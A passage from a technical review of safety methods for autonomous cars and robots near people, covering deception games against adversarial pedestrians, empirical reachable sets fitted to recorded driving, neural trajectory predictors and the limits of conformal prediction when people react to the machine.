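| Adversary who may leave the bound | 62.5% (62.5%) | 8.1% (84.4%) | 36.4% (36.4%) |
| Adversary who does not exploit beliefs | 5.2% (5.2%) | 7.4% (81.2%) | 1.0% (1.5%) |
| Noisily rational walker | 10.3% (10.3%) | 5.2% (54.5%) | 0.5% (0.7%) |

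Against an adversary who could leave the bound, the deception game failed more than four times as often as the car that guarded against every type. That cautious car completed fewer than one crossing in six, so neither would be usable against such an opponent. With an ordinary goal-seeking walker (last row), the deception game was safer than the cautious car and nearly always completed the crossing. This case is probably closer to everyday traffic, since pedestrians do not train against a car's inference algorithm. But people also do unexpected things without meaning to deceive anyone, and these simulations don't show how often this would take them outside the bound.

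The cautious car should never fail in theory, and in the small version it never did. Its failures here probably come from the neural networks, so they count against the first premise of the safety argument. The deception game's 36.4% failure rate mostly reflects violations of the second premise, because the rate was 5.7% when the same kind of adversary had to stay within the bound.

The same paper includes a test on Waymo's public collection of recorded traffic. A neural network called Motion Transformer forecasts up to 64 trajectories for an oncoming car, each with a probability. The bound allows the car's driver to deviate from any forecast that has a probability of at least 5%, by up to 2 m/s² in acceleration and 0.1 radians in steering. The problem has 200 variables, eight of them physical and three for each of 64 forecasts.

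The test covers a handful of runs at one intersection and gives no failure rates. Against a simulated adversary, the deception-game car got through the intersection. A car that guarded against every possible action swerved harder and sometimes left the road, and a car that only replanned with each new forecast failed every time. When the other car followed its recorded path, all three got through. The test shows that the method can run with a modern predictor, but provides little evidence about safety among real drivers. Its most useful finding is that the adversary could shift the network's forecasts sharply with small deviations. Frequent replanning, a common defence against bad forecasts, offers less protection if the forecasts are this easy to manipulate.

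### Counting on people to yield

All of these methods gain efficiency by expecting people to make room, at least some of the time. The main objection is that this transfers risk to people who never agreed to it. Suppose a self-driving car merges at 10 m/s, 15 m ahead of a driver travelling at 15 m/s. If the driver brakes at 3 m/s², matching speeds uses up 4.2 m of the gap. The remaining 10.8 m gives the driver 2.2 s to start braking, so a 3 s glance away from the road that would have been harmless before the merge now ends in a collision.

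The people in the merging car save time, and the driver behind has to pay closer attention. The published results don't measure that extra attention. Tian and colleagues report gains of up to 28% in the robot's reward, but they do not report how the other driver's reward changed. Some newer planners are designed to influence people. *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (2026) proposes a car that probes other drivers to find out what they intend and then steers their behaviour to reduce risk.

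The objection also has a longer-term side, because people learn. If self-driving cars regularly push in, other drivers may start braking earlier, and the recordings would then appear to confirm that people yield. Or they may close up the gaps to keep the cars out. A car that always gives way teaches the opposite lesson, since pedestrians can discover that it is safe to step in front of it. In each case, a bound that described people before the cars arrived may not describe them a few years later. Hu's certificate for belief-space filters assumes that the filter does not change how people behave, and Hu acknowledges that this may not hold when the car's actions strongly influence the other person. (This also undermines statistical guarantees, as a later section explains.)

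One reply is that people already impose on each other in this way. In the 200 replayed interactions, real drivers took positions that were safe only if the other driver cooperated. A car that never does this gets stuck at junctions, which delays and endangers others too. This seems right, but it only justifies relying on others about as much as human drivers do, and nobody has shown that these planners stay within that limit. A fleet could also repeat the same manoeuvre thousands of times a day, so a small excess of risk would add up.

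Designers can also keep the expectation of yielding out of the safety calculation. *SHARP* (Hu, Nakamura and Fisac, 2021) uses predictions of human behaviour only in the planner, which tries to avoid situations where the safety filter would have to step in. The filter still guards against the worst case. With human trajectories from Waymo's recordings, SHARP improved planning performance by at least 16% on average over a planner that did not anticipate the filter. If the prediction is wrong, the car loses time or comfort but stays safe. However, the filter still blocks any merge that depends on the other driver making room, so this approach only partly solves the freezing problem.

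In *Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games*, Pandya, Liu and Bajcsy (2024) let a robot influence people only while it has a safe way out. In their simulation, a robot arm and a human arm reach for two mugs and two bottles on a table. The simulated person prefers whichever kind of object the robot isn't reaching for, so the robot can reach for a bottle to prompt the person to take a mug. A neural network predicts the person's movements given the robot's plan. The robot then plays a safety game against an adversary limited to the likely movements.

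Across 1,000 trials, the robot reached an object in 1.9 s on average, compared with 2.6 s for a robot that guarded against anything the person might do. Its collision rate was 1.9%, against 1.4% for the more cautious robot, a difference that could easily be chance. Pandya and colleagues then replaced the cooperative person with two types of people absent from the network's training data. The collision rate was 1.8% with a person who never changed their mind and 3.8% with one who always went for whatever the robot seemed to be reaching for.

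The result for the stubborn person matters most for the objection. In an example run, the robot tried to make the person switch, detected after a few time steps that this wasn't working, and took a different object. It could do this because the bound still allowed for people who do not give way. When the simulated person was changing goals, the bound covered about 64% of the physically possible range of each control. The robot also had other objects to choose from, whereas a car halfway into a lane may have nowhere else to go.

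Another reply is to state explicitly that the guarantee relies on people yielding. In AIhub's *Interview with Haimin Hu* (2025), Hu asks whether it is enough for a car to avoid a fallen cyclist 99.9% of the time, and what follows if it can achieve this only by always stopping and waiting. Hu argues for adding firm guarantees under vetted operating conditions, like those for bridges and elevators. Regulators could then examine a condition such as "the driver behind will start braking within 2.2 s" and reject it if too many drivers are slower. *Safety with Agency* (2025) describes a line of research in which the filter adjusts its operational design domain to its current uncertainty about the person. Regulators would then have to vet the rule for changing the conditions as well as the conditions themselves.

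The replies are convincing for a machine that moves forward in reversible steps and commits only once the other person has begun to yield, but weak for one that removes "the driver does not yield" from its bound on the basis of a prediction alone. None of them addresses the concern about what people will learn. The simulations and replays cover single encounters that last seconds, and the simulated people remember nothing from one encounter to the next. Finding out whether drivers change their habits would require following the same drivers through months of sharing the road with these cars.

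## Data-driven bounds: sets fitted to recorded behaviour

An engineer who has recorded a thousand lane changes can fit a set around them and assume that the next driver will stay inside it. This requires no theory of what drivers want or interpretation of traffic law. The second premise of the safety argument then becomes that the next person will behave like the people recorded. Most methods exclude some of the recorded behaviour, because a single extreme swerve could otherwise make the set too large to be useful.

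Recordings of human behaviour matter most at high speeds. *Robust, Informative Human-in-the-Loop Predictions via Empirical Reachable Sets* gives the example of Volvo's City Safety, an automatic braking system that works without them. Below 35 mph (56 km/h), the system computes everywhere the car could be within the next half second and reacts if it detects an object there. At higher speeds, that region becomes so large that the system would keep interrupting the driver.

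### The smallest set that holds most trajectories

The empirical reachable set is the smallest region that contains a chosen share α of the recorded trajectories:

$$\min_{\Delta}\ \lambda(\Delta) \quad\text{such that}\quad \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{I}\{x_i\in\Delta\}\ \ge\ \alpha.$$

Here $x_i$ is one of the $N$ recorded trajectories, $\lambda(\Delta)$ is the size of the region $\Delta$, and $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the whole trajectory lies inside $\Delta$ and 0 otherwise. At α = 0.90, the region may leave out the tenth of the trajectories that would enlarge it most.

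Choosing which trajectories to leave out is a hard combinatorial problem. There are 3.9 million ways to drop 4 trajectories out of 100, and trying them all took 311 s. Driggs-Campbell and colleagues instead solve a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation in which some variables must be whole numbers. It has an upper edge $\overline{x}$ and a lower edge $\underline{x}$ for the region, and a switch $b_i$ for each trajectory:

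$$\min\ \text{area}(\overline{x},\underline{x}) \quad\text{such that}\quad \underline{x}\le x_i\le\overline{x}\ \text{ whenever } b_i=1,\qquad \sum_i b_i\ge\alpha N.$$

This took 0.04 s for the same problem. (The printed program has $(1-\alpha)N$ in the last constraint, which contradicts the paper's own definition and is probably a slip.)

The researchers collected 1,000 lane changes from ten people in a simulator, on a two-lane road with up to three other cars. They built one set for lane keeping and another for lane changing, using the driver's turn signal to mark the switch between them. They then trained a classifier to predict the switch from the surrounding traffic, so the method also works when nobody signals.

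The sets were scored on trajectories that were not used to build them. Accuracy is the share of these trajectories that stay inside the set. Precision measures how much smaller the set is than a generic one containing everything a car could reach at its current speed. A precision of 0.64 means the set is 36% as large as the generic one.

| Share kept (α) | Lane keeping: accuracy | Lane keeping: precision | Lane changing: accuracy | Lane changing: precision |
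|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 98% | 0.64 | 84% | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 72% | 0.72 | 68% | 0.43 |
| 0.80 | 63% | 0.79 | 66% | 0.51 |
| 0.50 | 31% | 0.91 | 48% | 0.75 |

At α = 0.90 the sets contain 90% of the trajectories they were fitted to, but only 72% and 68% of new ones. Part of this shortfall comes from the optimisation. Suppose we draw 100 random numbers between 0 and 1 and choose the shortest interval that contains 90 of them. There are 11 candidates, and the shortest is the one where the numbers happened to fall closest together. On average it will contain only about 85% of new draws. The problem is worse for trajectories, because the program can tighten the edges of the set at every time step, and a new trajectory has to stay inside at every step.

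At α = 1.00 the program drops nothing, so this kind of selection cannot explain why 16% of new lane changes still left the set. Either those drivers did something nobody had done in the recordings, or the classifier put them in the wrong mode. The published figures do not distinguish between these causes. The set was also nearly as large as the generic one, at 89% of its size.

Measuring size by area also affects which behaviour the program drops. Driggs-Campbell and colleagues report that the program removes extreme steering first and favours drivers who slow down, since a slow car covers less road. Most of the errors were in how far along the road a car would get. These errors matter because a machine that underestimates how quickly a car will arrive may pull out in front of it.

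Once the program has removed about 20% of the recordings, the set shrinks at a nearly constant rate. Driggs-Campbell and colleagues take this as a sign that the outliers are gone and the program has started to remove ordinary driving. This is useful for finding mislabelled data, but it's a doubtful guide to where a safety bound should stop. A driver who swerves round a dog is an outlier by this measure, but a nearby machine still needs to allow for that swerve.

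### Fitting limits on the controls

An empirical reachable set is a tube, a region of road that a planner can steer around. The zero-sum game behind a backward reachable tube requires a bound on the adversary's actions at each instant. Govindarajan, Driggs-Campbell and Bajcsy (2017), in *Data-driven reachability analysis for human-in-the-loop systems*, fit limits on the controls. They treat the driver's input as a disturbance with unknown limits, compute the forward reachable set for a candidate pair of limits, and compare it with recorded driving. They then search for the limits that give the highest precision while meeting targets for accuracy and risk. In a lane-changing example, the result had an accuracy of over 85% and a risk below 25%.

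An advantage of using physics is that the set can include combinations of behaviour that were not recorded. If one recorded driver braked hard and another steered hard, the set includes a driver who does both. The accuracy is still low for a safety argument, since up to one lane change in seven could fall outside the set.

Shih (2019), in *Predicting Stochastic Human Forward Reachable Sets Based on Learned Human Behavior*, notes that the recordings behind these limits all start from similar positions, so the fitted set will not suit two vehicles that approach each other from a different angle. Shih therefore makes the limits depend on where the vehicles are. Choi, Byeon and Hwang (2025), in *Data-Driven Closed-Loop Reachability Analysis*, likewise model the operator's control policy, because leaving it out can make the reachable set needlessly large.

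In Shih's experiment, eight people each steered a simulated vehicle through 50 encounters with a robot vehicle that headed straight for its goal. They could turn left, turn right or go straight. A simple statistical model trained to predict each person's choices was right 69% of the time when it used the vehicles' relative position and distance, and 78% when it also used the safety value from the collision game, calculated from each vehicle's side.

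To get a bound for the next 2 s, the method takes the most likely keys at each step of 0.2 s and notes the lowest and highest turning rates among them. It widens this range by a margin ε, simulates both vehicles one step ahead and repeats. Larger margins give larger sets, one inside the other. In one version, Shih measured how many of the recorded trajectories stayed inside each set:

| Margin ε | Trajectories inside |
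|---|---|
| 0.20 | 75.2% |
| 0.30 | 77.1% |
| 0.35 | 77.3% |
| 0.45 | 77.5% |
| 1.00 (all turning rates) | 100% |

More than doubling the margin gained only 2.3 percentage points, and the set covered the remaining 22.5% only when it allowed everything. This is because the keys correspond to turning rates of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, so a margin below 0.5 can never bring in a key that the model has left out. Most of the misses were probably people who pressed a different key from the predicted one, so a slightly wider margin helps little. The same applies on a road whenever the alternatives are distinct, such as turning or going straight on.

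### Six driving modes

*Prediction-Based Reachability for Collision Avoidance in Autonomous Driving* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2020) sets a separate action bound for each of six driving modes: decelerating, holding steady, accelerating, turning left, turning right and driving round a roundabout. A clustering algorithm sorted 2,365 actions from a T-intersection and 1,911 from a roundabout into these modes. Each action consists of an acceleration and a turning rate, and the bound for a mode is the smallest rectangle that encloses its actions.

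Li and colleagues took the actions from the forecasts of a predictor trained on recorded traffic, not directly from the recordings. If that predictor rarely forecasts hard braking, the rectangles will leave out hard braking even if it occurs in the recordings.

A backward reachable tube for this problem takes hours to compute, so Li and colleagues calculated one for each mode in advance, plus a seventh that allows everything the other car can physically do. On the road, the software repeats four steps:

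1. It forecasts the other car's path and works out the acceleration and turning rate that the path implies.
2. It checks which rectangles contain that action. If none does, it uses the tube for the physical limits.
3. Otherwise it picks a mode and looks up that mode's tube.
4. If the robot car has reached the edge of the tube, the safety controller takes over. A separate controller does the same for kerbs.

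In simulation, a robot car followed a path at 2 m/s while another car crossed that path. The simulation covered three cases at the intersection and three at the roundabout, each with 10 or 20 starting positions. Across all six cases, the cars came within half a metre of each other 32 times without a safety controller, twice with the mode-based tubes and once with the physical limits.

The mode-based tubes kept the robot car closer to its planned path in five of the six cases. In the best of these, the average deviation fell from 4.7 to 2.9 m. In the sixth it rose from 2.0 to 3.4 m, and at one point the car was 16.7 m off its path. The safety controller had pushed it towards a kerb while avoiding the other car, and the kerb controller then pushed it further in the same direction. A better model of the other driver would not have prevented this.

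These results test the tubes but not the predictions, because the other car did exactly what the software had forecast. Li and colleagues say so, and they state the guarantee as a product:

$$p_{\text{safety}} = p_{\text{predict}} \times p_{\text{mode}}.$$

The first factor is the probability of the forecast path, and the second is the probability that the path belongs to the chosen mode. If both are 90%, the guarantee is 81%. A car that was safe in only 81% of encounters would be unacceptable, so the formula mainly shows how good the two predictions would have to be.

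### What a neural predictor outputs

Predictors have improved a great deal since then. A typical one is a neural network that takes in a map and everyone's recent movements. For each future moment $t$, it returns a mixture of Gaussians over where a given road user will be:

$$\hat\mu_t = \sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i\,\mathcal{N}(\bar x_{t,i},\,\Sigma_{t,i}).$$

Each of the $K$ Gaussians represents one way the situation could develop, such as a left turn. The weight $p_i$ is the probability of that development, $\bar x_{t,i}$ is the expected position and the covariance $\Sigma_{t,i}$ describes the spread around it. The output therefore separates uncertainty about which manoeuvre a driver will choose from uncertainty about how the driver will carry it out. Other predictors use a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into plausible examples, and represent uncertainty with a set of sampled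 paths.

A bound made by cutting the mixture off at 99% can contain far fewer than 99% of the true futures. In *Safety Evaluation of Motion Plans Using Trajectory Predictors*, Chakraborty, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested such bounds with the AutoBots predictor on nuScenes, a public collection of about 15 hours of driving in Singapore and Boston. The 99% regions contained only 55% of the true futures in Singapore, even though the predictor had been trained on data from that city.

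Chakraborty and colleagues show that if a predictor gave the true distribution of positions, the smallest region with a probability of 100% would be the forward reachable set. With Gaussians, however, the modeller has to pick a cutoff below 100%, and the reliability of the resulting region depends on whether the predicted probabilities are right.

Their method, FORCE-OPT, adds what the raw forecast lacks:

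1. **A set.** An optimisation finds a small region that holds the required probability across all the Gaussians together. A likely manoeuvre gets more room than an unlikely one.
2. **A correction for past errors.** The software compares forecasts with what happened in 35,220 other cases and inflates the regions until they would have contained enough of the true positions. This is conformal prediction, which the next section explains.
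3. **A fallback.** A running estimate of model confidence, like the one in the planning-based methods, tracks how well the predictor is doing with the road user in view. When it drops too low, the monitor switches to a wider set.

The inflation factors in the second step show that the predictor's estimate of its uncertainty grows too slowly over time. With five Gaussians, the factor rose from 1.9 at the first future time step to 31.7 at the sixth. It would have stayed about the same if the estimate had grown at the right rate. Using one Gaussian instead of five raised the factor at the sixth time step to 53.4, because a single best guess is often far from what the driver does.

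The resulting monitor flags a planned path if it crosses another road user's set. The table gives the results for Singapore. A false alarm is a safe plan that the monitor flags, and a missed collision is an unsafe plan that it does not flag.

| Source of the set | Coverage | False alarms | Missed collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor's 99% region | 54.8% | 1.2% | 33.3% |
| Nakamura and Bansal's method | 86.8% | 7.3% | 36.4% |
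| Range of predicted controls, no correction | 97.4% | 19.7% | 0% |
| FORCE-OPT without fallback | 90.0% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
| FORCE-OPT, falling back to the range of predicted controls | 94.9% | 13.4% | 0% |
| Physical limits | 99.5% | 43.7% | 0% |

FORCE-OPT has far fewer false alarms than the physical limits and misses few collisions. Without the fallback, however, it reached only 90% coverage against a target of 95%. The method in the third row is the closest to a true action bound. It takes nearly the whole range of plausible controls that the predictor gives for each manoeuvre and allows the driver to use any of them at any moment. It covers 97.4% without any correction, but much of the slack comes from allowing a driver to hold the most extreme controls throughout.

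Coverage is a poor guide to missed collisions. A version of Nakamura and Bansal's method that keeps only the central 3% of the predicted controls covered nearly as much as FORCE-OPT but missed twelve times as many collisions. The number missed depends on whether the uncovered positions lie on the robot car's intended path.

The evidence on missed collisions is also limited. All the percentages in the last column are multiples of 1/33, which suggests a test with 33 collisions. A monitor that catches all 33 could still miss up to 9% in the long run. Since nuScenes contains only safe driving, Chakraborty and colleagues created the collisions by changing the robot car's path so that it reached the crossing point at the same time as the other road user, who still behaved normally. The test therefore measures how well the monitor catches the robot car's bad plans, and it includes little unexpected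 human behaviour.

*On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) points out that conformal methods guarantee a set will contain a new sample with a given probability, but the set can still be far from the true reachable set. For example, if 3% of drivers make a U-turn at some junction, a set with 95% coverage can leave out the U-turn entirely. A car that meets 200 drivers there in a day would then encounter about six whose behaviour falls outside the bound.

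### Recent monitors and planners

*Conformal Predictive Monitoring for Multi-Modal Scenarios* (2025) uses a diffusion model to generate possible futures and corrects the predictions according to the driving mode. It can take the modes as given or learn to predict them. Earlier monitors of this kind gave a single interval for how safely the system would behave. If a driver may either pass well to the left of the robot or drive straight into it, that interval has to span both outcomes and is too wide to be of much use.

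Using a forecast to choose between paths creates another problem. If the forecast can be wrong by up to a metre in either direction and the planner picks the path with the largest predicted clearance, it will tend to pick a path whose clearance was overestimated. *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* (2026) corrects the whole pipeline, including the planner's choice, and certifies a minimum distance for the selected path.

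The correction was 1.43 m at first, so only 68.7% of the selected paths had a certificate that ruled out an overlap. Scoring each path by its average clearance over the worst of the forecast futures reduced the correction to 0.03 m and raised that share to 87.3%. The certificates held in 93.3% to 96.7% of new cases, against a target of 90%. The system only assesses paths, so something else has to decide what the car should do for the 12.7% without such a certificate.

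*Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) goes further by putting the learned set into the planner. It also uses a different kind of recording, which covers the last few seconds of the particular driver in view. The set initially includes only slight accelerations, up to about 0.2 m/s² along the road and 0.1 m/s² sideways. Whenever the driver does something outside the current set, the software enlarges the set just enough to include it. The car always keeps a backup path that avoids everywhere the driver could go under the current set, while its main path is planned for speed and comfort.

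They tested the planner on difficult scenes from NGSIM, a collection of recorded American highway traffic.

| Planner | Collisions | Smallest gap | Mean speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single forecast | 27.3% | 0.31 m | 19.9 m/s |
| Fixed limits of ±3 m/s² | 0% | 6.53 m | 15.8 m/s |
| Set learned from the driver | 0% | 1.48 m | 19.3 m/s |

The learned set gave nearly the same speed as the single forecast, without the collisions. But the collision rates are consistent with a test of only 11 scenes, so this is little more than an encouraging demonstration.

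Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their safety proof depends on the learned set, and they rely on updates to make the set match real driving. But each update comes after the driver has left the set. A car that accelerates sideways at 0.1 m/s² moves 0.8 m in 4 s, the length of the planning horizon, so at first the backup path allows for little more than that. If the driver cuts in at 1 m/s², the allowance jumps to 8 m, and the robot car may already be inside it. All of the method's gain in speed comes from starting with a set that is probably too small. Engineers could start with the worst case instead, but the set only ever grows, so the car would never become less cautious.

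### A wrong label and a confident mistake

The simplest way a method that sorts behaviour into modes can fail is by picking the wrong mode. Suppose an oncoming car is 30 m from a junction at 10 m/s, and the software labels its driver as decelerating, with a range of −3 to 0 m/s². Under that label, the car can't reach the junction in less than 3 s. The robot car needs 2.8 s to clear the junction, so it enters. If the other driver had only lifted off the accelerator for a moment and now speeds up at 1.5 m/s², the oncoming car arrives after 2.5 s. The software can change the label as soon as the forecast changes, but by then the robot car is already in the junction.

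Li and colleagues' fallback does not help here, because it applies only when an action lies outside every rectangle. Speeding up at 1.5 m/s² is typical of the accelerating mode, so it lies inside that mode's rectangle. Wrong labels usually confuse two ordinary kinds of behaviour, so the fallback usually misses them.

Their classifier may also make such mistakes more likely. When an action lies in several rectangles, the printed formula weights each mode by the inverse of the action's distance to the nearest edge of that mode's rectangle. An action 0.10 inside the left-turn rectangle and 0.01 inside the roundabout rectangle gets a 91% probability of being roundabout driving, although it fits a left turn better. A safer rule would guard against every reasonably likely mode, as the deception game does with types of pedestrian. This would make the tubes larger, but the car would no longer depend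 on picking the single correct mode.

The empirical reachable sets have a similar weakness. With all recordings kept, the lane-keeping set is 36% as large as the generic set, and the lane-changing set is 89% as large. If the classifier wrongly predicts that a driver will stay in lane, the driver gets less than half the room the method would otherwise allow.

A confident but wrong forecast is harder to guard against, since there may be no second mode to include. Farid, Veer and colleagues write in *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles* that mispredictions are frequent, because forecasting people's paths is uncertain, and that they can lead a planner into unsafe decisions. Suppose a predictor expects a driver to go straight on, with a standard deviation of 0.5 m to either side, but the driver turns left and ends up 8 m away. That error is 16 standard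 deviations, and no reasonable inflation of the region would cover it. The correction for past errors doesn't require the region to cover it, because a 95% target allows one forecast in twenty to be wrong by any distance.

The remaining protection is the running estimate of confidence, which works only once the driver does something that contradicts the forecast. Sometimes this happens early enough, as with the U-turn in Nakamura and Bansal's test. But a pedestrian waiting at the kerb perfectly matches a forecast of standing still, so the predictor's confidence keeps rising until the pedestrian steps out.

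## Statistical coverage, and why interaction breaks it

Conformal prediction aims to limit how often forecasts are wrong. It compares past forecasts with what people went on to do, and makes each new prediction set large enough that a chosen share of people, such as 90%, will stay inside. Like any statistical correction, it cannot identify which of the people waiting at a kerb will step out. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes the method as needing no assumptions about the predictive model and only minimal ones about the data. Those minimal assumptions are doubtful for a machine among people, because they fail when people react to what the machine does.

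### From past errors to a radius

Split conformal prediction, the most widely used version, needs some recordings held out from the predictor's training, called calibration cases.

1. Run the predictor on each of the $n$ calibration cases and measure its error, for example the distance between where it expected a pedestrian to be in 2 s and where the pedestrian actually was.
2. Sort the errors from smallest to largest.
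3. Choose a failure probability δ and take the $p$-th smallest error, where $p = \lceil (n+1)(1-\delta) \rceil$ and the brackets mean rounding up. Call this error $C$.
4. Draw a circle of radius $C$ around every new forecast.

With 99 errors and δ = 0.1, $p$ = 100 × 0.9 = 90. If the 90th smallest error is 0.8 m, the car plans as if each new pedestrian will be within 0.8 m of the forecast.

The proof that this works at least 90% of the time rests on exchangeability. Errors are exchangeable if their joint probability stays the same however we reorder them, so the order of the cases carries no information. Independent draws from one distribution are always exchangeable. Ignoring ties, the argument runs as follows:

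1. Add the new pedestrian's error to the 99 old ones and rank all 100.
2. Since the order carries no information, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100.
3. If its rank is 90 or lower, at most 89 old errors are smaller, so it does not exceed the 90th smallest old error and the pedestrian is inside the circle. If its rank is 91 or higher, at least 90 old errors are smaller and the pedestrian is outside.
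4. The probability of being inside is therefore 90/100.

For any $n$ and δ, with $R_0$ as the new error, the same steps give

$$P(R_0 \le C) = \frac{p}{n+1} \ge 1-\delta.$$

Ties can only raise the probability. If $p$ is larger than $n$, there is no such error and the radius is infinite. A finite radius therefore needs at least 9 calibration cases for δ = 0.1, and far more for a very small δ.

The proof does not depend on the quality of the predictor. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) point out in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* that the guarantee holds even for an arbitrarily bad predictor, but the sets are then useless. A predictor that guessed positions at random would need an enormous circle to reach 90% coverage.

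The 90% is also an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have collected. With one particular set of 99 cases, the true coverage usually lies between 84% and 95%. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 cases, which narrows the range to 88% to 92%.

### Coverage for one person

The guarantee also averages over everyone the car meets, so a set with 95% coverage could leave out every U-turn at the junction described earlier. Suppose 5% of the people at a crossing step out, but the predictor always forecasts waiting. Its error is at most 0.3 m for people who wait and at least 1.5 m for those who step out. About 94 of the 99 calibration cases will be people who waited, so the 90th smallest error is at most 0.3 m, and the circles miss every person who steps into the road.

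This average is called marginal coverage. Conditional coverage would require 90% for each kind of person in each situation, and Angelopoulos and Bates note that no method can guarantee it in the most general case. A partial remedy is to calibrate separately for groups such as children and adults, so that each group gets its own 90%. But the car must be able to tell the groups apart in advance. If it could recognise people who are about to step out, it would have little need for the circle, so they are not a usable group.

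In *SPARC*, Hossain, Teusch and Müller (2026) forecast how a person's joints will move and try to identify the difficult cases by scoring how far each situation lies from the training data. On Human3.6M, a standard collection of motion recordings, the 10% of cases with the highest scores had 1.79 times the average error. A robot could switch to a more cautious mode for such cases, or engineers could calibrate them separately. Hossain and colleagues still describe obtaining strong conditional guarantees without further assumptions as an open problem.

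### Single steps and whole trajectories

A guarantee for each moment is much weaker than one for a whole encounter. If a forecast has 95% coverage at each of 20 time steps, and misses at different steps are independent, the person stays inside the predicted region for all 20 steps only 36% of the time. Hossain and colleagues target 95% coverage in their main prediction sets for each coordinate of each joint at each step. Over 25 steps, one wrist has 75 such intervals, and nearly four will miss on average.

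*Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022) guarantees coverage of the whole trajectory by dividing the allowed failure probability δ equally among its $T$ steps. Each step is calibrated to fail with probability at most δ/$T$, so the probability that at least one step fails is at most the sum, δ, whether or not the failures are independent.

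Dividing δ across the steps makes the radius larger. In the first experiment, δ was 0.05 and $T$ was 20, so each step could fail only 0.25% of the time. With 2,000 calibration trajectories, the radius was the 1,996th smallest error, compared with the 1,901st for a single step at 5%. Adding the per-step failure probabilities also overstates the risk, because a person who strays from the forecast at one step usually strays at the next. Of 500 simulated test trajectories, 498 (99.6%) stayed within the radius at every step, against a target of 95%.

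Engineers can avoid some of this excess by recording only the largest error in each calibration trajectory. Each trajectory then contributes one number, and a single ranking of these numbers covers all the steps. In *Scalable Safe Long-Horizon Planning in Dynamic Environments*, Tonkens, Sun and colleagues instead use functions called copulas to model how errors at different times depend on each other.

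### Planning with the sets

Lindemann and colleagues feed the radii to a planner that works out several steps ahead, carries out the first and then plans again. For a machine that must keep a distance ε from a pedestrian, the planner only accepts positions with

$$\lVert x_\tau - \hat{Y}_{\tau|t} \rVert \ge \epsilon + C_{\tau|t}.$$

Here $x_\tau$ is the machine's planned position at time τ, $\hat{Y}_{\tau|t}$ is the pedestrian's position at τ as forecast at time $t$, and $C_{\tau|t}$ is the radius for that forecast. If the pedestrian is within $C_{\tau|t}$ of the forecast, the true distance between machine and pedestrian is at least ε. So if the planner finds an acceptable plan at every step, the machine stays at least ε from the pedestrian throughout with probability at least 1 − δ.

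Unlike a safety filter, this planner has no fallback, so the theorem must assume that an acceptable plan always exists. The planner's sets are also tubes rather than bounds on actions.

The second experiment used CARLA, a driving simulator, with a car crossing an intersection among four pedestrians. The car broke the distance rule in one of 100 runs, and the theorem allows five. This result is encouraging for the design, but it doesn't test the theorem as stated, because Lindemann and colleagues had to depart from it. Each run lasted 60 planning steps, but they calibrated for only 30 because they had too few recordings. They also let the planner relax the distance rule when it could find no other plan, and used the smallest radius where several were available.

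Scenario optimisation is an older alternative that needs no prediction set. The planner looks for the best plan that would have been safe against all $N$ sampled human trajectories. If the problem is convex, then by a standard result a new trajectory will make the plan unsafe with an average probability of at most $d/(N+1)$, where $d$ is the number of quantities the planner can adjust. With 99 samples and 10 adjustable quantities, that is 10%. The plan can pass close to a forecast on a side where no sampled person went, which a circular prediction set would forbid. However, longer plans have more adjustable quantities and so need more samples, and avoiding a pedestrian is rarely a convex problem, since the car can pass on either side. The bound also assumes that the next person's trajectory comes from the same distribution as the samples.

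Both methods therefore assume that people behave as they did in the data, whatever the machine does. Lindemann and colleagues consider this approximately true for a car that drives cautiously enough not to affect pedestrians. In their tests it had to be true, because the pedestrians followed trajectories collected beforehand.

### The circularity

On a real street, the assumption fails in the following way:

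1. Engineers calibrate on recordings of people around a car that runs one version of the planner.
2. The resulting radius changes the car's plan. It might now brake earlier and leave more room.
3. People respond to the new plan, for example by crossing in front of the car more often.
4. The new forecast errors no longer come from the same distribution as the calibration errors. A new error is not equally likely to have every rank, and the proof breaks down at its second step.

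Recalibrating on new recordings changes the radius again, which changes the plan and, in turn, people's behaviour. Game-theoretic driver models represent this kind of reaction explicitly, but conformal prediction does not model it.

Suppose the radius needed for 90% coverage is $0.3 + 0.5\,r$ metres when the car plans with radius $r$, because people move less predictably when the car leaves them more room. Recordings of people around a car that plans with no margin give a radius of 0.30 m. Once the car uses 0.30 m, the radius needed rises to 0.45 m. Repeating the recording and update gives 0.525 m, then 0.5625 m, and the values approach 0.6 m, where the radius in use equals the radius needed. Coverage is below 90% in every round of this process.

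If people reacted more strongly, so that the needed radius was $0.3 + 1.2\,r$, the radius would be 0.30, 0.66 and 1.09 m in successive rounds and would keep growing. People may instead walk more steadily when a car keeps its distance, in which case the original radius is larger than necessary and the car is too cautious.

### Recalibrating in rounds

Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, deliberately repeat this loop until the radius stops changing. In each round, they collect 250 trajectories with the current planner, recalibrate, and move the radius most of the way to its new value. One version of the method also retrains the predictor every round.

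Their proof requires each round of calibration, planning and reaction to shrink the difference between any two distributions of behaviour. In the example above, a slope of 0.5 meets this condition and a slope of 1.2 doesn't. When the condition holds, the rounds converge to a single fixed point, and the usual coverage guarantee applies there but not in the rounds leading up to it.

The tests used simulated vehicles that plan around each other, with 200 runs for each method. A miss is a forecast whose circle did not contain the other vehicle, and success means reaching the goal within 30 s without a collision.

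| Vehicles and method | Misses (allowed) | Collisions | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, no prediction sets | – | 43.0% | 57.0% |
| Two, calibrated once | 0.3% (15%) | 0% | 90.5% |
| Two, recalibrated in rounds | 12.4% (15%) | 0.5% | 96.5% |
| Two, recalibrated and retrained | 4.1% (15%) | 1.5% | 97.0% |
| Three, no prediction sets | – | 35.2% | 24.5% |
| Three, calibrated once | 40.4% (10%) | 2.3% | 88.5% |
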